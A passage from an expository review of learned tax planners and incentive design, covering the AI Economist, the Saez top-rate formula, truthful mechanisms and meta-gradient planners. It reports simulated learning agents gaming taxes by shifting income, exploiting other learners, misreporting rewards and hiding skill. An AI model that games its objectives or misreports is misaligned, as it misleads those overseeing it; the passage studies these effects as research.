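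If the planner keeps the hours at 10 and 20, the highest utility it can now give the less skilled person is 106.25. It can raise that utility by having the person work only 5.7 hours, earn 57 coins and end with 131 coins. Cutting the hours loses little at first, because the tenth hour was barely worth the effort. But the smaller income makes this option much less tempting to the more skilled person, who could have earned the missing coins easily.

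| | Less skilled person's utility | More skilled person's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Planner sees skill | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Planner sees only income | 114.3 | 126.5 | 240.8 |

### Getting truthful reports

A planner could ask people about themselves if it made sure they gained nothing by lying. Suppose a painting is worth 10 coins to one person and 7 to another, and each submits a sealed bid. Tacchetti and colleagues compare three pricing rules. If the highest bidder wins at a price fixed in advance, people exaggerate. If the winner pays their own bid, people bid less than the painting is worth to them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so people do best by bidding what the painting is worth to them. The first person's bid then affects whether they win, but not the price. If the second person bids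 7, the first person wins the painting for 7 coins with any higher bid, and misses a gain of 3 coins with any lower one. Bidding above 10 changes the outcome only when it makes them win at a price above 10, which is more than the painting is worth to them.

By the revelation principle, any result that people reach in the equilibrium of some mechanism can also be reached with one in which everyone reports truthfully, so the planner can consider only truthful mechanisms without losing any achievable result. The proof is to put a program between the people and the original mechanism. If bidders in an ordinary auction would each bid half their true value, the program asks for the true value and bids half of it for them. Nobody has a reason to lie to the program, because it already plays their best strategy.

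Budget balance, the requirement that payments in equal payments out, is harder to combine with honesty. In the auction, 7 coins go to the planner. If it returned them to the two bidders in equal shares, the loser could bid 9, raise the price to 9 and receive 4.5 coins instead of 3.5. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no mechanism can in general guarantee honesty, efficiency and an exactly balanced budget. (Tacchetti and colleagues attribute the conflict to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which is about voting.)

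The planner can refund part of the payment if each person's refund depends only on other people's bids. Suppose a third bidder values the painting at 4, and each person receives a third of the lower of the other two bids. The planner then returns 5 of the 7 coins, and nobody can raise their own refund by changing their bid. Tacchetti and colleagues describe neural networks that learn more elaborate refunds of this kind.

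Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that incentive compatibility mostly doesn't apply to learning agents in complex simulations. They point out that everyone may already know the payoffs, and that an agent's preferences are just its reward function, which changes whenever the planner changes the incentives. This is reasonable for a game with public payoffs but less convincing for their own tax experiments, where the planner doesn't know the agents' skills. The planner changes how much an agent keeps but not how easily it earns, so a skilled agent can still gain by earning as little as an unskilled one.

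### Taxes and lump-sum transfers

An income tax requires the planner to observe income, and people can shift, relabel or hide it. Diamond and Saez (2011) report in *The Case for a Progressive Tax* that Americans rushed to exercise stock options in 1992, before the top tax rate rose in 1993. After a 1986 reform, businesses reorganised so that their profits counted as personal instead of corporate income.

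The high earners in Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy learned to shift income between tax years, which lowers their total tax when rates fall as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in tax, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 60. If the rates are reversed, the steady earner pays 20 and the other still pays 60. Zheng and colleagues saw no income shifting under the American federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

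The planner needs only a list of who belongs to the economy to make an equal lump-sum transfer, though outside a simulation people might move in to claim it or register twice. Lump sums that vary with skill would solve the two-person problem completely, but the planner would have to observe each person's skill to set them.

### Deriving the Saez tax

Saez (2001), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, found the best tax rate by asking what happens when the planner changes it slightly. Suppose a rate τ applies to income above a threshold z\*, people above the threshold earn z on average, and the planner raises τ by a small amount dτ.

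- **Mechanical effect.** If nobody changes their behaviour, each top earner pays (z − z\*)dτ more on average.
- **Welfare effect.** The planner values a coin in a top earner's hands at G coins of public revenue, so it counts the taxpayer's loss as G(z − z\*)dτ.
- **Behavioural effect.** The share of each extra coin that people keep falls by a proportion dτ/(1 − τ). With elasticity e, average income falls by ez dτ/(1 − τ), and the planner loses a fraction τ of that in revenue.

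The fall in earnings has almost no further effect on the taxpayers' own welfare. They had chosen their hours so that the last coin was only just worth the effort, so giving it up costs them next to nothing. At the best rate, the three effects cancel:

(1 − G)(z − z\*) = ez τ/(1 − τ)

Writing a for z/(z − z\*) and rearranging gives

τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + ae)

The number a is large when few people earn far more than the threshold, so a higher rate then raises little money. Diamond and Saez put the threshold for the top 1 per cent of American taxpayers at about $400,000 and their average income at about $1.2 million, so a is 1.5. Raising the tax rate on their income above the threshold by one percentage point brings in an average of $8,000 from each of them before they respond. At an elasticity of 0.25 and the top rate of the time, 42.5 per cent, their response reduces this by about $2,200. At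 a rate of 72.7 per cent, it cancels the full $8,000, so a further increase would raise nothing.

With G = 0, meaning that the planner gives no weight to an extra dollar for top earners, and a = 1.5, the best rate depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity e | ae | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 73% |
| 0.87 | 1.305 | 43% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 18% |

Diamond and Saez use 0.25 as a mid-range estimate for real taxpayers. The other two figures come from the AI Economist, where Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.87 from the agents' behaviour but found that the Saez tax worked best with an elasticity of about 3. A small welfare weight on the rich affects the best rate much less than these differences do. At an elasticity of 0.25, raising G from 0 to 0.04 lowers the best rate by about one percentage point.

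The same reasoning gives a rate for every income level. Raising the marginal rate in a narrow band of incomes takes money from everyone above the band but discourages only the people inside it. *G* then becomes the average welfare weight of everyone above the band, and *a* becomes income times the density of people at that income, divided by the share of people above it. Zheng and colleagues' Saez tax uses this version.

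The elasticity depends partly on what the planner observes. Diamond and Saez cite a study that estimated it at 0.57 for the taxable income of top earners but only 0.17 for their income before deductions. With a = 1.5, the best rates would be 54 and 80 per cent respectively. A government that abolished many deductions could therefore set a higher rate, because people would have fewer ways to reduce their taxable income without earning less.

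### When one person's response affects another

The derivation assumes that people choose their hours well, that all the lost revenue comes from this tax and this year, and that one person's response doesn't change anyone else's income. The last assumption fails in Gather-Trade-Build. When the tax on the most skilled builder rises, that agent buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the agents who gather them earn less.

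According to Stantcheva's lecture, ordinary price changes leave the formula unchanged. This result assumes that the planner has enough other taxes to offset the effects of price changes on particular groups, and that no individual is big enough to move prices alone. Zheng and colleagues' planner has only an income tax, and its market has four or ten traders, so the result gives little reason to expect the formula to hold there.

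Other effects on third parties can raise or lower the best tax rate. The economist Jones considers top earners whose innovations raise everyone's income. Taxing them slows the arrival of new ideas, so the best top rate is much lower. Stantcheva's lecture covers the opposite case, where top earners gain partly by bargaining for a larger share of what others produce. If e_b is the part of the elasticity that comes from bargaining, the rate that raises the most revenue is (1 + ae_b)/(1 + ae). If the elasticity is 0.25 and half of it comes from bargaining, this rate rises from 73 to 86 per cent.

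The formula also implies that the best marginal rate at the highest income is zero, as it is for the more skilled person in the two-person example. Nobody earns more than the highest earner, so raising the marginal rate at that person's income collects no extra money and only discourages work. Saez dismisses this result as irrelevant to real economies, because in American data people above $30 million still earned about twice that threshold on average. It may matter more in a simulation, where the highest earner may be one of four agents.

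### Paying for actions, sharing a fund and giving information

A planner that pays for an action has to observe it, and agents may then perform the action without producing the benefit. In Cleanup, a game that researchers often use to test such payments, agents collect apples that grow only if someone clears waste from a river with a cleaning beam. The game gives no reward for cleaning. Yang, Wang and colleagues' planner pays agents for firing the beam. An agent could collect that payment by firing at clean water, unless the planner also checked whether the beam had removed any waste.

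A planner that divides a common fund equally needs to know only the fund's total, but one that divides it in proportion to contributions must know how much each player gave. A planner might instead reward the fraction of their money that people give, so that giving 2 coins out of 2 counts the same as giving 10 out of 10. It would then need to know what everyone started with, and a player with 10 coins who could hide 8 would give 2 and appear to have given everything. Koster and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with people because the experimenters had handed out the coins. A planner can also decide who shares with whom. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) notes that earlier learned planners often changed the connections between players or the sharing rules of small groups.

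A planner can change behaviour by giving people information, without paying them. Tacchetti and colleagues describe simulated bidders who met repeatedly in auctions where the winner pays their own bid. These bidders learned to collude on low bids more often than bidders in second-price auctions did, but telling them the lowest bid that would have won made the auctions more competitive. To do this, the planner needs a record of past bids. It also has to choose carefully what to reveal, because a cartel could use a published list of who bid what to catch members who broke the agreement.

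### Planners that learn what to pay

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) presents the prisoner's dilemma planner that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, which switched from rewarding cooperation to penalising defection. The planner sees what both players did, then adds to or subtracts from each player's payoff. The difficulty is that the players have already acted, so a payment can affect only their later choices, through what they learn from it.

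Baumann and colleagues therefore had the planner look one learning step ahead. For each player, it calculated how a change in payments would alter that player's next update, and how that update would alter total payoffs. It then multiplied the two effects for each player and added up the results to find which way to adjust the payments.

They tried this in three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting. In chicken, defecting is better only against someone who cooperates, and in stag hunt, only against someone who defects. Each figure is the probability that both players cooperate at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

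| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner active for 4,000 rounds | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner may only move payoffs between players | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner estimates expected payoffs from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Cooperation in stag hunt continues without the planner because it is already an equilibrium, and the players only needed help to reach it. The budget-balanced planner struggles in that game because it can't make mutual defection worse for both players at once. Its results there also varied greatly between runs.

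The bottom row may best show how a planner would perform in practice, because a real planner would seldom know the exact expected payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, estimating them cut cooperation by more than a third and raised the average payment from 0.77 to 3.31 a round. The planner's objective also penalized payments very little in these experiments, multiplying their size by only 0.0002.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) removed the planner and let agents transfer reward to one another. Each agent adjusts its transfers according to how much reward it collects after the recipients have learned from them. In the Escape Room game, one agent has to pull a lever and lose 1 before another can leave through a door and gain 10. Pairs of agents came close to the best possible total of 9, because the one that left learned to reward the one that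 pulled the lever. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. After long training, the apple picker also rewarded cleaning shots that missed the waste, perhaps because its partner had stopped missing and it no longer had any reason to distinguish hits from misses.

Agents with this ability can also exploit those without it. When Yang, Li and colleagues paired such an agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent paid the learner to cooperate while defecting itself. Their total payoff was about −3, compared with −2 when both cooperate. Recipients in these experiments can't refuse a payment, which makes them easier to influence. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, treats payments as contracts that the agents propose and vote on. It cites a 2005 proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that binding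 promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player makes them alone.

In 2021, Yang, Wang and colleagues returned to a central planner but still had it learn through the agents' updates. In an Escape Room with five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the planner reached the best possible score of about 26. The three who leave earn 30 in total, from which 2 is subtracted for the other two agents' effort and about 2 for payments. A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the approach used in the AI Economist, succeeded in only one run out of eight. A payment below 1 doesn't make up for the effort of pulling the lever, so the agents don't pull it and the planner learns nothing.

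Taxes give a planner more to learn from, because agents earn something at almost any rate, so the new planner's advantage in Gather-Trade-Build was smaller. It beat the federal schedule and a reimplementation of the AI Economist on equality times productivity, with less equality than the federal schedule but more output. The comparison used four runs on a smaller map, each a tenth as long as those of Zheng and colleagues. Early in training, the planner taxed skilled agents until everyone had nearly the same income. This raised the score at once, and output collapsed only after the agents had adjusted.

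This method gives the planner access to each agent's internal parameters and how they change with every payment, which no government has. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing this information with models fitted to the agents' behaviour. The 2020 study had tested such models with agents who pay one another, and the agents still solved Escape Room, though more slowly.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that payments tuned to one scale of rewards often fail on another. A payment of 1 may be enough to induce cooperation in one prisoner's dilemma but far too small if every payoff is ten times as large. In the paper's method, agents instead exchange the difference between their rewards, so when one defects and the other cooperates, they swap payoffs. Cooperating is then best at any scale, whatever the other player does.

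The exchange relies on agents reporting their average rewards honestly, but under Altmann and colleagues' formula an agent gains by lying. Suppose two cooperators each receive −1. If one claims an average of −3, the other loses 2 and the liar gains 2. Incentive compatibility therefore matters even when every agent is a program, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could bring unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation.

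In two other papers, the planner learns about agents from how they respond. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), each payment must both reveal something about the agents' hidden costs and steer them towards the behaviour the planner wants. The planner in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) sees only noisy records of what agents did in one season and uses them to set the next season's payments. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses rankings of how well whole groups withstood disruption to work out individual rewards that would encourage the better behaviour. It assumes that the full state of the system is visible and the times of the disruptions are known.

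### Limits a designer may want

A planner that learns about individuals gives them a reason to mislead it. Someone who works hard for a small payment this year reveals that a small payment is enough, and may get no more next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after Soviet factories that held back output so that planners wouldn't raise their targets. A designer can prevent it by giving the planner no memory of individuals, but the planner then learns more slowly. Memory may also be impractical. Diamond and Saez consider some theoretical tax systems too complex to put into practice because they depend on a person's whole history of earnings and spending.

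Zheng and colleagues let their planner see each agent's holdings and previous year's income but required it to set one tax schedule for everybody, and they write that "all taxation is anonymous". In a small economy, the rule protects individuals less than it seems to. With four agents, only the most skilled builder earned enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins, so the rate for that bracket was in effect a personal tax. The rule would protect individuals better in larger populations, or with brackets that always contain several agents.

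A cap on rates limits the damage if the planner's estimate of how people respond is wrong. For example, a planner that estimates an elasticity of 0.25 might choose a top rate of 73 per cent when rates are capped at 50 per cent. If top incomes follow a Pareto distribution with parameter a = 1.5 and the elasticity e is constant, revenue at rate τ is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^(ae). The cap then costs about 14 per cent of the revenue if the estimate is right. If the true elasticity is 3, the capped rate raises more than ten times as much as the planner's choice would have. But a cap can also make a planner useless. In Escape Room, a limit of 0.9 on each payment would leave everyone in the room.

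Personalised taxes are harder to argue against in terms of welfare. Tall people earn more on average, and nobody can become shorter to save tax. Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl pointed out in 2010 that standard theory therefore recommends taxing height. If the planner knew that the more skilled person in the two-person example was also the taller, it could charge the taller person 75 coins and give both a utility of 125. Diamond and Saez reject such a tax because it violates horizontal equity, the principle that people in the same position should pay the same. A welfare function that depends only on utilities cannot include that principle, so a designer who accepts it must impose it as a limit on the planner.

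Few people apply the principle without exceptions. Many governments pay benefits for disability and old age, which are also personal characteristics, and most people see these benefits as fair because they respond to need. Deciding which characteristics may affect taxes and benefits is a value judgement, and a designer can make it by accident. With enough data about individuals, a learned planner could infer who is likely to be skilled from many seemingly harmless details and tax them accordingly, even if no one had proposed taxing personal characteristics. Zheng and colleagues warn that richer data could make individual taxation possible, and call for a serious debate before anyone tries it.

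## Training a tax planner while the taxpayers learn

In two-level learning, agents learn their best response to a policy while the planner learns the policy. Each side's learning keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Even an example with one worker paying a flat tax shows what can go wrong.

Suppose the worker earns 10 coins an hour, and utility is the coins they keep minus half the square of the hours worked. At a tax rate of τ, they do best by working 10(1 − τ) hours and earning 100(1 − τ) coins. The planner's objective is to raise as much revenue as possible to support people who can't work. Revenue is highest at a rate of 50 per cent, which raises 25 coins.

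If the planner tries 60 per cent, income stays at 50 coins and revenue rises to 30 until the worker reacts. Once the worker has cut back to four hours, income is 40 and revenue is 24. A planner that updates its policy before the worker reacts learns that higher rates are better and keeps raising them. At 100 per cent the worker stops working. Neither side then has anything to learn from, because the worker keeps nothing from extra hours and a small tax cut raises no revenue until the worker happens to try working again.

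The worker's problem is also unstable. An hour of work that used to bring 5 coins after tax now brings 4, so what the worker learned under the old rate is out of date. Learning is harder still with several agents because, as Zheng and colleagues note, an agent can easily mistake another's experiments for chance. Tacchetti and colleagues compare such learners to two pedestrians who collide because both step aside in the same direction.

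### An economy with a known answer

Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner, the AI Economist, in an economy simple enough for tax theory to solve. A hundred agents each choose once how many hours to work, up to a limit of 100. Their hourly wages range from 1.24 to 159.1 coins. The planner sets the tax rates beforehand and shares the revenue equally. If c is an agent's income after taxes and transfers and l is its hours, its utility is

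u = c − 0.0005 l^3.5

An agent with wage w works until the effort of a little more work outweighs the pay, which happens when

(1 − τ)w = 0.00175 l^2.5

(This ignores the hundredth of its own tax that each agent gets back.) Without taxes, the least skilled agent works about 14 hours and earns 17 coins, while the most skilled works about 96 hours and earns 15,300. Hours are proportional to (1 − τ)^0.4, so the elasticity is 0.4 for everybody. Nobody's hours affect anyone else's wage. Saez derived his formula for these conditions.

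Over five training runs, the AI Economist learned a tax schedule nearly identical to the formula's, and the two welfare scores did not differ significantly. Both were well above the scores with no taxes or with the US federal schedule. So two-level learning can find the best taxes when agents don't interact. Agents do interact in Gather-Trade-Build, which has no known solution to compare the learned taxes with.

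### The agents' world and the planner's view of it

The map is 25 by 25 squares for four agents, or 40 by 40 for ten. Building a house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins depending on skill. Agents can't cross water or other agents' houses, and materials grow back slowly after someone gathers them.

Agents can also trade by posting offers to buy or sell one unit at a price from 0 to 10 coins. Each offer stays open for up to 50 steps. If an agent bids 8 coins for a stone while two others are already asking 3 and 7, the bidder gets the cheaper stone for 3 coins, because the older offer sets the price.

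Zheng and colleagues used two layouts. In Open-Quadrant, passages connect four areas. The least skilled builders start in the area with wood, and the most skilled start in the area with no resources. In Split-World, water separates ten agents into two groups. One group has wood and stone, and the other has only stone.

| | Each agent | The planner |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The 11 by 11 squares around it | Not visible |
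| Skill | Its own | Not visible |
| Coins, wood and stone | Its own | Everyone's |
| Last year's incomes | Everyone's, without names | Everyone's, with names |
| Market and current tax rates | Visible | Visible |
| Choices | One of 50 actions at each step | A rate for each of seven tax brackets, every 100 steps |

The 50 actions are four moves, 44 possible offers, building and doing nothing. The planner chooses each rate from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules.

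### How the AI Economist trains both sides

Each policy is a neural network that turns an agent's or the planner's observations into a probability for each possible action. All agents share one network, but they behave differently because their skills, locations and belongings differ. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes actions more likely when they bring more reward than expected and limits how far one update can change the policy.

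The agents first train alone, and then the planner gradually takes control of the taxes. Some of the settings below come from tables in Zheng and colleagues' 2021 preprint.

1. **Learn to work without taxes.** This phase lasts 50 million steps. The utility cost of labour starts low and gradually rises to its full level. At full cost, an untrained agent that wandered about for a whole run without earning anything would lose 210 units of utility, while the 10 coins from a first house would add less than 8. Such an agent could easily learn to do nothing.

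2. **Bring in taxes gradually.** The highest rate that the planner may set starts at 10 per cent and rises over 27 million steps. Extreme taxes at this stage would leave the agents with no reason to improve.

3. **Make the early taxes random.** The planner receives a bonus for unpredictability, measured by the entropy of its policy. For each bracket, entropy is 3.09 if the planner is equally likely to pick any of its 22 options (21 rates, or no change) and 0 if it always picks the same one. The bonus shrinks over 50 million steps.

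4. **Collect experience.** Thirty copies of the economy run for 200 steps each. With four agents, this produces 24,000 agent decisions but only 60 tax schedules.

5. **Update the agents faster than the planner.** The agents' network gets 40 updates and the planner's gets four, with a learning rate a third as large. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat until the economy has run for a billion steps with taxes, or ten million tax years.

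The random taxes most directly address the problem in the worker example. Agents can see the current rates, so a network trained under many tax schedules can respond to a new one at once. A worker trained this way would immediately switch to working four hours when the tax rose to 60 per cent. The planner would then see revenue of 24 coins instead of the misleading 30.

Training was still unsteady. Welfare fell as the random taxes were introduced, began to rise after about 30 million steps, and fluctuated for some time afterwards. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the randomness too quickly, welfare failed to improve because agents that had not yet learned to respond well gave the planner misleading feedback about each tax.

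### What the planner learned

On the Open-Quadrant maps, the AI Economist beat the Saez tax by these margins:

| | Utility weighted by inverse income | Equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents | 8% | 12% |
| Ten agents | 2% | 8.6% |

It also had the highest average score on all four Split-World maps, although on one of them its lead over the federal schedule in equality times productivity was not statistically significant. In the first version of the paper, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported a gain of 16 per cent over the Saez tax. They had estimated the elasticity in the Saez formula from the agents' behaviour, whereas for the later version they searched for the elasticity that produced the best results. The stronger baseline may explain part of the drop from 16 to 12 per cent.

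With four agents, the learned schedule sets its highest marginal rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the ranges just below and above, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Compared with the other taxes, it moved 46 per cent more wealth from the most skilled builder to the other agents, and the least skilled agents earned 9 per cent more from trading.

Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of these schedules. One plausible reason for this shape is that a builder who earns 300 coins pays the tax on the 39–160 range whether or not they build another house. A 50 per cent rate there would collect 60.5 coins from that builder without reducing the reward for the next house. A low rate above 160 coins then keeps the builder working and buying wood and stone from the others. Trade was highest under the learned taxes, and across all the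 tax systems more trade was associated with higher average income and more equality.

Repeated runs with different random starting points produced similar tax schedules. On Zheng and colleagues' distance measure, the median gap between two runs with the same map and objective was 0.15, compared with 0.57 between runs with different ones. The schedules are therefore unlikely to be accidents of training, though every run used the same method and could share the same weaknesses.

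The agents also learned to specialise without being programmed to. Less skilled builders gathered and sold wood and stone, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to differences in skill. But in Open-Quadrant, skill also determines where an agent starts, and the best builder starts far from any materials, so geography probably contributed.

High earners often shifted income between tax years, and the learned schedule gave them a reason to. Suppose it charged 50 per cent on income between 39 and 160 coins and 10 per cent on everything else. A builder earning 180 coins in each of two years would pay about 133 coins in total. Earning 300 in one year and 60 in the other would reduce the total to about 93. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming, to distinguish it from evasion, which the simulation rules out because agents can't hide income.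 The more agents gamed the AI Economist's taxes, the more revenue it lost, but it still raised more than any of the other systems. Preventing gaming would not have served its objective if doing so reduced welfare overall.

### Why the Saez tax did worse

Zheng and colleagues estimated their elasticity of 0.87 by training agents under a range of flat taxes and comparing total income with the share that agents kept. But when they tried other values in Saez's formula, welfare was highest at about 3 for both objectives.

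They attribute the gap mainly to interactions between agents, since taxing the best builder also lowers the gatherers' incomes. The formula omits this loss, so the rate it gives is too high. Using a higher elasticity brings the rate back down.

The value of 3 is therefore better understood as a correction than as a measurement. A flat tax of 50 per cent would reduce total income by about 45 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87, and by almost 88 per cent with an elasticity of 3. The agents did not respond that strongly. The value may also correct for more than interactions. The flat-tax estimate used everyone's income, so it already included some of the effect of the builder's taxes on the gatherers. The formula ignores tax gaming and assumes a large population, and raising the elasticity could partly make up for those errors too.

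The choice of objective affects this comparison too, as it did the one between the Saez tax and the federal schedule. Zheng and colleagues chose the best elasticity for each objective but used inverse-income weights in the formula throughout. So on equality times productivity, they compared a planner trained for that objective with a formula designed for a different one. The gains on weighted utility, 8 and 2 per cent, provide a fairer comparison.

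Even those gains have two possible sources. The AI Economist can set seven rates, and it can change them every year in response to the data it receives. The other taxes did not include a fixed seven-rate schedule tuned to this economy by trial and error. Comparing against one would have shown how much of the gain came from the shape of the tax and how much from adjusting it every year.

### High taxes on low incomes

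Tacchetti and colleagues object that the AI Economist's plan had marginal rates above 50 per cent at all incomes, and up to 80 per cent on low ones. They call this regressive and doubt that it would be politically acceptable. Their description doesn't match the four-agent schedule in the published study, which had low rates on incomes between 9 and 39 coins, so it may refer to the earlier version or another setting.

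High tax rates on low incomes don't necessarily make poor people worse off if the planner pays the revenue back in equal shares. Suppose the rate is 80 per cent on the first 20 coins and 50 per cent above that, and two people earn 20 and 200 coins. They pay 16 and 106 coins in tax, and each gets 61 back. The poorer person ends with 65 coins and the richer one with 155. The poorer person pays a larger share of their income in tax but still gains 45 coins overall.

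This reply answers only part of the objection. The poorer person keeps only a fifth of each coin earned, and many people would think it unfair to give someone on 20 coins less reward for extra work than someone on 200. Neither of the planner's objectives gives any weight to this kind of fairness. The planner will also underestimate the harm if real people give up on work more readily than the simulated agents do. Tacchetti and colleagues see such differences as a basic problem for this kind of research.

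Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready to be used as real policy. Their agents are few and perfectly self-interested, with simple utility functions and a narrow range of ways to earn a living. Tax schedules whose rates rise and fall with income are also harder to explain to the public than simpler schedules that score lower. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of taxes holds only if agents have no responses beyond the actions the designer gave them. Real taxpayers can hide income or move abroad.

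In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past data may break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method avoids this problem because the agents adapt to each new policy, and this is one of its main selling points. The argument holds inside the simulation, but whether real people would adapt in the same way depends on utility functions and options that the designers chose.

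### Letting the taxpayers learn first

The AI Economist reduces the instability by making the agents learn faster than the planner. A more thorough remedy is to put the agents' learning inside the planner's. The agents learn under a fixed policy in an inner loop, and the planner adjusts that policy in an outer loop based on how they learned. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) starts every inner loop with new, untrained participants, so the planner never faces participants who are still adjusting to its previous policy.

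If the planner knows how the participants learn, it can also differentiate through their learning, working out how a small change in policy would affect its score many updates later. Suppose the worker in the first example closes a tenth of the gap between their current hours and their best hours with each update. After k updates, a tax change has had a fraction 1 − 0.9^k of its full effect on hours. A planner that maximises revenue k updates ahead, and keeps adjusting until the rate stops moving, settles at

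τ = 1/(2 − 0.9^k)

| Updates the planner looks ahead | Tax rate it settles at | Revenue at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 91% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 61% | 23.9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25.0 |

A planner that looks one update ahead, as Baumann and colleagues' did in the prisoner's dilemma, would still leave this tax far too high. Balaguer and colleagues used inner loops of 50 updates for two-player games and ten for a common-fund game. Their planner maximises its total score over the whole loop, so outcomes while the participants are still learning also count.

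A planner that has no access to the participants' internal workings can still learn by trial and error. At each outer step, Balaguer and colleagues made 256 slightly altered copies of the planner, ran a full inner loop with each, and moved the planner towards the copies that did best. Their 10,000 outer steps require 128 million rounds of participant learning, which is feasible only because the games are tiny.

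In 12 two-player games, both versions did as well as the best of the alternative strategies, and in the prisoner's dilemma they did significantly better. But the "planner" in these games was one of the two players and maximised its own payoff, so the results show that it could steer a learner but give little evidence of whether the learner benefited. The common-fund game is a better test because the planner maximised the participants' average earnings. Balaguer and colleagues gave the four participants unequal endowments, and the learned rule for sharing the fund produced more welfare than equal shares, random shares or either of two proportional rules. It still outperformed them in tests with 236 groups of people, though many participants dropped out and the analysis excluded the 39 per cent of responses that a computer had filled in at random.

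Training new agents from scratch for every planner update would take a lot of computation in Gather-Trade-Build, where agents spend 50 million steps learning to work before taxes are introduced. If the planner made 5,000 outer updates, as in the common-fund game, this phase alone would take 250 billion steps, compared with 1 billion for all of the AI Economist's training with taxes.

### Several governments at once

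A tax planner is a Stackelberg leader, since it commits to a policy and the taxpayers respond. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies several governments that each lead in this way and compete with one another. Each government taxes its own households' income and wealth, and the households decide how much to work and save. The governments also tax capital, which flows away from those with above-average rates.

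During training, each government keeps its policy fixed for several steps while its households, who can see the policy, act at every step. The hundred-step tax years in Gather-Trade-Build serve the same purpose. Training also introduces competition between governments gradually. Capital hardly moves at first, and its mobility rises by a thousandth of its final value with each simulated history, so governments learn to deal with their own households before they face rivals.

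With two governments, the new method produced average output 4.1 per cent higher than independent PPO, in which every government and household learns separately. The Gini coefficient for income was 5 per cent lower (26.3 per cent, against 27.7), but households consumed 4.8 per cent less. Independent PPO had the lowest output of the three rival methods. The new method's output was less than 1 per cent higher than that of the other two, a difference well within the margin of error, but it distributed income more equally than they did, since both had income Ginis above 35 per cent.

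With five governments the pattern changed:

| Training method | Years before the economy failed (maximum 300) | Income Gini | Output per group (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 297.2 | 36.0% | 5.29 |
| MAPPO | 285.4 | 36.5% | 5.37 |
| MAA2C | 275.9 | 36.7% | 5.64 |
| Guo and colleagues | 300.0 | 29.4% | 5.21 |

Guo and colleagues' method produced the lowest output of the four, which they describe as a trade-off. This follows largely from their chosen score, which multiplies the logarithm of output by one minus the Gini coefficient. Reducing output from 5.64 million to 5.21 million, a fall of almost 8 per cent, lowers the logarithm by only 0.5 per cent. Reducing the Gini from 36.7 to 29.4 per cent raises the other factor by nearly 12 per cent. A government that learned this objective well would readily give up output for equality, so the low output is not a sign of poor training.

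### Learning to predict the taxpayers

Another way to make training more efficient is for the planner to practise on predictions. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict how a group of agents will respond to a policy. The model includes what the paper calls agents' hidden traits, such as skill.

The planner first runs its current policy in the real simulation. One network infers every agent's traits from each complete run, while the model learns to predict what happens next given those traits and the policy. During a run, the planner has only the events so far, so a second network learns to estimate the same traits from those. The planner then trains on both real and imagined runs.

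In a test where the planner placed five facilities for eight agents with different tastes, this method reached the final score of ordinary PPO in fewer training steps than any rival, and then exceeded it. Zhang and colleagues also tried it in Gather-Trade-Build with four agents and new taxes every 100 steps. The economy was about as productive as under a planner trained with PPO, and considerably more equal. A planner that trained on imagined runs without inferring traits gained some equality, but output fell so much that equality times productivity was lower than with the new method.

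The mathematical argument for the method assumes that an agent with given traits always responds to a policy in the same way. That was true in the facility test, where the agents followed fixed rules. In the tax test, the agents were still learning, so a model fitted to their earlier behavior could give the planner wrong predictions of their current behavior. Training the planner on imagined runs takes fewer resources, but the agents' responses still change as they learn.

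Inferring skill also brings back the ratchet effect, because a skilled agent that learns over many runs may do better by working like an unskilled one. Zhang and colleagues compare welfare and prediction errors, which would not show whether any agents had begun hiding their skill.

### How to tell that training has failed

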